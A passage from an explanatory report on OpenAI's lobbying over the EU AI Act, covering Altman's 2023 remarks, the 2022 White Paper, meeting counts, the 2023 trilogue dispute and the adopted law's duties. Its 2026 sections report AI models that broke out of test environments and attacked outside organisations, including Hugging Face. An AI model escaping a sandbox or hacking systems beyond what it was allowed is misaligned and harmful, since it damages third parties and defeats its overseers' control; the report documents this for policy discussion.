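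The Decoder thought Altman was only stating the obvious, and the fact that he repeated the condition in Paris after the row gives that reading some support. The Stanford results weaken it, because OpenAI's largest shortfalls were in things it had chosen not to publish. Altman was probably both sincere in London and trying to influence the draft law.

Critics called Altman inconsistent because he made the London remark eight days after his Senate testimony. He answered in 2023 that he wanted licences only for more powerful future systems. That answer is harder to accept now that such systems exist.

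OpenAI's message had already changed by early 2025. Axios (2025) reported that the top AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and competition with China. *Star-Spangled AI*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, likewise described OpenAI's new economic blueprint as a sign that leading developers were backing away from their earlier support for regulation.

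In June 2026 Altman went to Washington to argue against making developers get federal approval before they release a model, according to people familiar with his message cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. Instead, he wanted Congress to give the Commerce Department more money and scientists to test models. President Trump had just asked companies to submit their models for voluntary testing for up to 30 days before release, and Altman's proposal would have kept that testing voluntary.

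This is hard to reconcile with his Senate testimony. A licence to develop powerful systems is not quite the same as permission to release each model, but a government agency can refuse either. In 2023 Altman proposed giving an agency that power, and three years later, with far more capable models on the market, he opposed a version of it. His position changed more over those three years than it did between his testimony in Washington and his remarks in London.

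In September 2026 OpenAI called for binding national rules in the United States. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that AI's growing role in AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked for common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, and mandatory reporting of serious incidents, but only for the handful of laboratories building the most capable systems. The call followed several incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and other developers had got into outside systems during testing, according to Shah (2026), in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

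Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) treated this as a reversal, and Lehane wrote that OpenAI was now supporting some California bills it had not endorsed before. But he did not ask for the government approval that Altman had opposed in June. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists mandatory safety evaluations before deployment among OpenAI's requests to Congress. Lehane's post describes such evaluations only as something OpenAI does itself before it uses a new model more widely inside the company. He wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop, which could eventually lead to something like a licence, but he left open who would enforce them.

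Altman and OpenAI have fairly consistently preferred rules that apply only to highly capable AI systems and exempt smaller developers. They have been much less consistent on whether a government should be able to block a release.

### What OpenAI did in the EU

OpenAI has acted as if it intends to stay in the EU. After Dublin, it announced offices in October 2024 in Paris and in Brussels, a city Altman had skipped in May 2023. It announced another in Munich in February 2025. Since February 2024, its Irish subsidiary has provided ChatGPT to users in the EU.

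OpenAI also signed the voluntary AI Pact in September 2024, and in July 2025 it said it would sign the voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. It was not under much pressure to sign the Code, as Meta refused and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI now has a form that customers can use to request the model documentation they need under the law and to complain about its compliance with the Code's copyright chapter.

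But Europeans have often had to wait for new products. In April 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's memory feature to paying subscribers outside Europe and South Korea. It released an advanced voice mode outside the EU in September 2024 and in the EU about a month later. The video generator Sora came out in December 2024 and reached the EU at the end of February 2025. In early 2025 OpenAI expanded Operator, an agent that could use a web browser, from the United States to many other countries, but not to the EU. It also launched Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, outside the EU first.

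OpenAI rarely explained these delays in detail. After the Sora launch, Altman wrote on X that the company wanted to offer its products in Europe but had to comply with regulation. He said Europeans should expect later launches and that OpenAI might be unable to offer some products there. The post made the same point as his London remark, but about individual products, and it drew much less attention.

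The AI Act is unlikely to have caused the early delays, because none of its duties applied yet when OpenAI held back memory, voice and Sora. The law's ban on inferring people's emotions at work or in schools, which some commentators connected with the late voice mode, did not apply until February 2025, months after the voice mode had arrived. The EU's privacy law is a more likely reason, since it already applied, as OpenAI had found in Italy.

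## Did the remark or OpenAI's lobbying change the AI Act?

The London remark almost certainly did not change the AI Act. Altman's main complaint was that GPT-4 might count as high-risk, and Parliament's negotiators had moved away from that idea in April 2023, more than a month before he spoke. OpenAI had lobbied against the high-risk classification since 2022 and may have contributed to the negotiators' shift, but much larger companies opposed the classification too. The biggest cuts to the rules for models like GPT-4 came after France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties in autumn 2023, partly to protect their own AI companies.

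### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

Four weeks after the remark, TIME published documents it had obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests. According to Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, they show that OpenAI had been lobbying for a weaker law for a year. Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the law would treat general-purpose AI as high-risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees seemed afraid of overregulation but "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

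According to TIME, OpenAI sent a seven-page White Paper to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. That date is clearly right, although the Commission's copy carries a reference number dated 11 May 2023, just before Altman's tour. The paper responds to drafts of the Act from mid-2022 and discusses GPT-3 but not ChatGPT.

Much of the paper was about the exemption in the Council's draft for providers that excluded all high-risk uses. A provider lost this exemption if it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI argued that the clause rewarded companies for not studying misuse, since they would then have no reason to expect any. It wanted to keep the exemption for any provider that regularly assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The criticism of the drafting was fair, but OpenAI's solution would have freed it from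 all the high-risk requirements in return for work it said it was already doing. The Council did not adopt the change and kept the clause in its December 2022 text.

OpenAI also objected to an amendment from Parliament's April 2022 draft report. The amendment would have classified a system as high-risk if it generated text that "would falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", which fairly describes most of GPT-3's output. OpenAI wanted lawmakers to delete the amendment and rely on the separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. The amendment does not appear in the text that Parliament adopted in June 2023.

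In education and employment, OpenAI wanted narrower high-risk categories. The draft covered AI for "advertising vacancies" and "assessing students", and OpenAI worried that this would include helping an employer write a job description or a teacher write exam questions. It proposed limiting the categories to uses that materially affect someone's opportunities, and it largely got what it wanted. The adopted law refers to "targeted job advertisements" instead of advertising vacancies, and it exempts many systems that do not materially influence a decision.

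OpenAI's last main request was for faster safety updates. A provider of a high-risk system has to repeat its conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the requirements, after any substantial modification. OpenAI wanted to exempt changes made for safety, as long as the provider reversed any that turned out to be harmful. The adopted law has no such exemption, although changes the provider planned for in its original assessment do not count as substantial. The lack of an exemption was probably a small loss for OpenAI, which admitted in a footnote that the assessment might not apply to it.

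### How much credit does OpenAI deserve?

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, said OpenAI had used the public benefits of AI to mask its financial interest in a weaker law. "They got what they asked for," she told Perrigo. That was true of the amendment on human-seeming text and mostly true of education and employment, but OpenAI did not get the new exemption it wanted for general-purpose systems or the one for safety updates.

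Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, summed up the White Paper as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. The complaint is slightly unfair, because OpenAI did offer to write two of its practices into the law. But it offered them as conditions for an exemption, not as a minimum that every provider would have to meet.

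An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers and that the draft had "evolved substantially" since then. The spokesperson also said OpenAI supported the late addition of foundation models as a separate category, and did not dispute what the company had asked for.

It is harder to show that OpenAI's requests caused the changes. For example, the company welcomed a proposal to let the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list, and the adopted law allows this. But the Czech presidency of the Council had proposed it in July 2022, two months before OpenAI wrote its paper. Leufer said the new exemption for systems that merely aid human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But Uber and other companies also wanted narrower high-risk categories, and the Council's December 2022 draft already excluded systems whose output was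 "purely accessory" to a decision.

In Parliament's version, a listed use was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023). A provider that thought its system posed no such risk had to notify regulators, and faced penalties for misclassifying it. Parliament's legal service later criticised a revised version of this exemption for leaving companies too much room to decide for themselves.

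The White Paper is also unlikely to explain the most important change, the separate category for foundation models. MEPs made that change, but TIME's documents show that OpenAI sent the paper to the Commission and the Council. OpenAI's meetings with MEPs in March 2023 are more likely to have influenced the decision.

OpenAI also stayed in contact with the Commission. On 31 March 2023, in the same week that Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, OpenAI demonstrated the chatbot's safety features to Commission officials. An employee told them that "learning by operating", OpenAI's term for releasing a model and adjusting it as people use it, was very important. OpenAI also told the officials that it could instruct a model to refuse dangerous requests, though Perrigo points out that researchers had already found ways around such refusals.

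### The lobbying counts

Most of the figures on AI Act lobbying come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. The group's *Byte by byte* counts 277 meetings on AI that MEPs registered in 2023, up to 12 October. Of these, 185 were with companies and trade associations, and only about one in ten were with civil society groups. OpenAI had seven meetings, four of them in March. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had the most.

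The imbalance was larger at the top of the Commission. Of the 97 meetings senior officials held on AI that year, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

These numbers show who had access to MEPs, but not who persuaded them. They include only the meetings that MEPs chose to register, and MEPs rarely publish what visitors said. But Kim van Sparrentak, one of the MEPs who later spoke of blackmail, said that in her meeting OpenAI presented ChatGPT, assured her that it was doing all it could to make AI safe, and asked for "flexibility".

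OpenAI accounted for less than 4 per cent of the industry meetings with MEPs, and others were already making its arguments. Microsoft and Google also wanted the heaviest duties to fall on companies that use a general-purpose model for a high-risk purpose. The US government had raised the issue of technical limits in October 2022, seven months before Altman did so in London. It argued that applying the risk-management rules to every provider of general-purpose AI would be "technically difficult and in some cases impossible", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

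### Why the remark came too late

In March 2023 the two MEPs leading work on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, were still proposing to classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk if they produced complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a conservative German MEP, objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". MEPs registered 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month that year.

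The approach had changed by 14 April, 40 days before the London remark. A draft from that day, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), contains Article 28b, with separate duties for "foundational models". The political groups reached a broad agreement at the end of April, according to Digital Watch's *EU Parliament finalises text of AI Act ahead of key committee vote* (2023), and the committees adopted their text on 11 May.

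The April draft was stricter than the May text in two ways. It required providers to check the identity of businesses that built on their models, which included getting a copy of an identification document and a promise to use the model lawfully. It also required providers to disclose their use of copyrighted training data. MEPs dropped the identity checks and reduced the copyright duty to a "sufficiently detailed summary" before Altman publicly complained about either. They also added a duty to reduce energy use, so the changes did not all favour developers.

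The full Parliament voted on 14 June, three weeks after the remark, and adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Article 28b kept the seven duties for all foundation models that it had in May, and the three additional ones for generative AI. If Altman had frightened MEPs, the effect would have appeared in this text. Tudorache had said in May that he did not expect any dilution, and he was right about Parliament's position.

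OpenAI's lobbying may have kept its models out of the high-risk category, but the company probably influenced the law most by releasing ChatGPT, which gave MEPs the reason to regulate those models. Parliament's first draft report, from April 2022, contained no amendments on general-purpose AI as such, according to Open Future's *IMCO-LIBE draft report*. A year later, new systems such as ChatGPT led MEPs to reconsider their text and postpone a committee vote planned for 26 April, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*.

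### The dispute in autumn 2023

No published record connects Altman's remark to what the governments did months later, and France and Germany had their own reasons for acting as they did. The remark could in theory have influenced the governments, because they had not yet settled their response to Parliament's new category and Altman had met the leaders of France, Germany, Spain and Poland that week.

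Former Google and Meta researchers started the French company Mistral in May 2023 and raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, wrote that the draft's rules for foundation models would in effect prohibit European large language models. He also helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs. Over the summer, Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels with O in charge of EU relations. In Germany, Aleph Alpha was raising about $500 million to build its own models.

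By October, the trilogue negotiators were considering several levels of duties. The strictest would apply to "very capable" foundation models and might include regular checks by independent auditors. Microsoft wanted to regulate only the most capable models and sent governments a paper supporting this on 13 October, four days before the plan became public. Google wanted negotiators to reject the new level.

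In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The three governments then proposed what they called mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. Developers would publish basic information about each model and would face no sanctions at first. The governments wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, as Microsoft and OpenAI had also argued.

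The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, so they needed only one more country to block the law in the Council. Spain, which held the Council presidency, therefore had to take them seriously. Days before the final trilogue, Spain still did not have their support, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* blames the dispute on intense lobbying by large American companies, including visits by the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Those companies certainly stood to gain, but the group's own research gives stronger evidence for the role of Mistral and other European firms. These firms could tell their governments that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on American models, an argument OpenAI could hardly have made.

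### What the adopted law requires

The final trilogue began on 6 December 2023 and ended in a deal late on 8 December. The deal became Regulation 2024/1689, which entered into force in August 2024. The regulation has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, with basic duties for all such models and additional duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU.

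The law presumes that a model belongs in this second group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This threshold already appears in a negotiating text from 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold, and can argue that its model is an exception. OpenAI never published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at about twice the threshold.

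| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Every foundation model: identify and reduce foreseeable risks, with independent experts | Systemic-risk models only: assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Testing and security | Every foundation model | Systemic-risk models only |
| Interpretability | "Appropriate" levels | No duty |
| Training data | Checks for suitability and bias; for generative AI, a summary of copyrighted data | A public summary of all training content and a policy for respecting copyright |
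| Energy | Reduce consumption and make it measurable | Document known or estimated consumption |
| Illegal output | Safeguards for generative AI | No duty in this chapter |
| Serious incidents | No duty in Article 28b | Systemic-risk models only: report to the Commission |

Most of the duties Parliament proposed therefore apply only to the most capable models, and some were dropped. This helped smaller developers such as Mistral much more than OpenAI. Developers of open models, which Mistral was then releasing, are also exempt from most of the documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

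France, Germany and Italy got a weaker version of the codes of conduct they wanted. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind providers whether or not they sign it. Companies can also help write the code, which gives them another way to influence the rules. OpenAI signed the code for general-purpose models in 2025. It had earlier contributed to that code, according to its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*.

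Altman got what he wanted on his main complaint. The Act does not treat GPT-4 as high-risk just because someone could use it to rank job applicants, but this was already true of Parliament's draft when he complained. He also asked for a different definition of general-purpose AI. Legislators rewrote it, but the new definition covers any model that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks, which clearly includes OpenAI's.

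The adopted law also removed some difficulties OpenAI might have had in complying. It has no interpretability duty for general-purpose models, which was probably the hardest requirement to meet in Parliament's draft. The required summary of training data covers more material than Parliament had asked for, but it can be fairly general. In the December negotiations, Parliament itself proposed an explanatory paragraph that would let a provider list its main datasets and describe the rest in words. That is much less demanding than having to "legally warrant" every copyrighted item, which Altman had feared.

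### Enforcement in 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI may be one of the first companies to face these powers. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the attacks had affected any organisations in the EU.

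On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Reuters repeated the report the same day. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the Commission could open them in December or January. As of 6 December, it had not announced any. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

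It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, and lawyers disputed its reach in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models were being tested at the time. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and providers of systemic-risk models must address risks from developing them as well as from selling them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.
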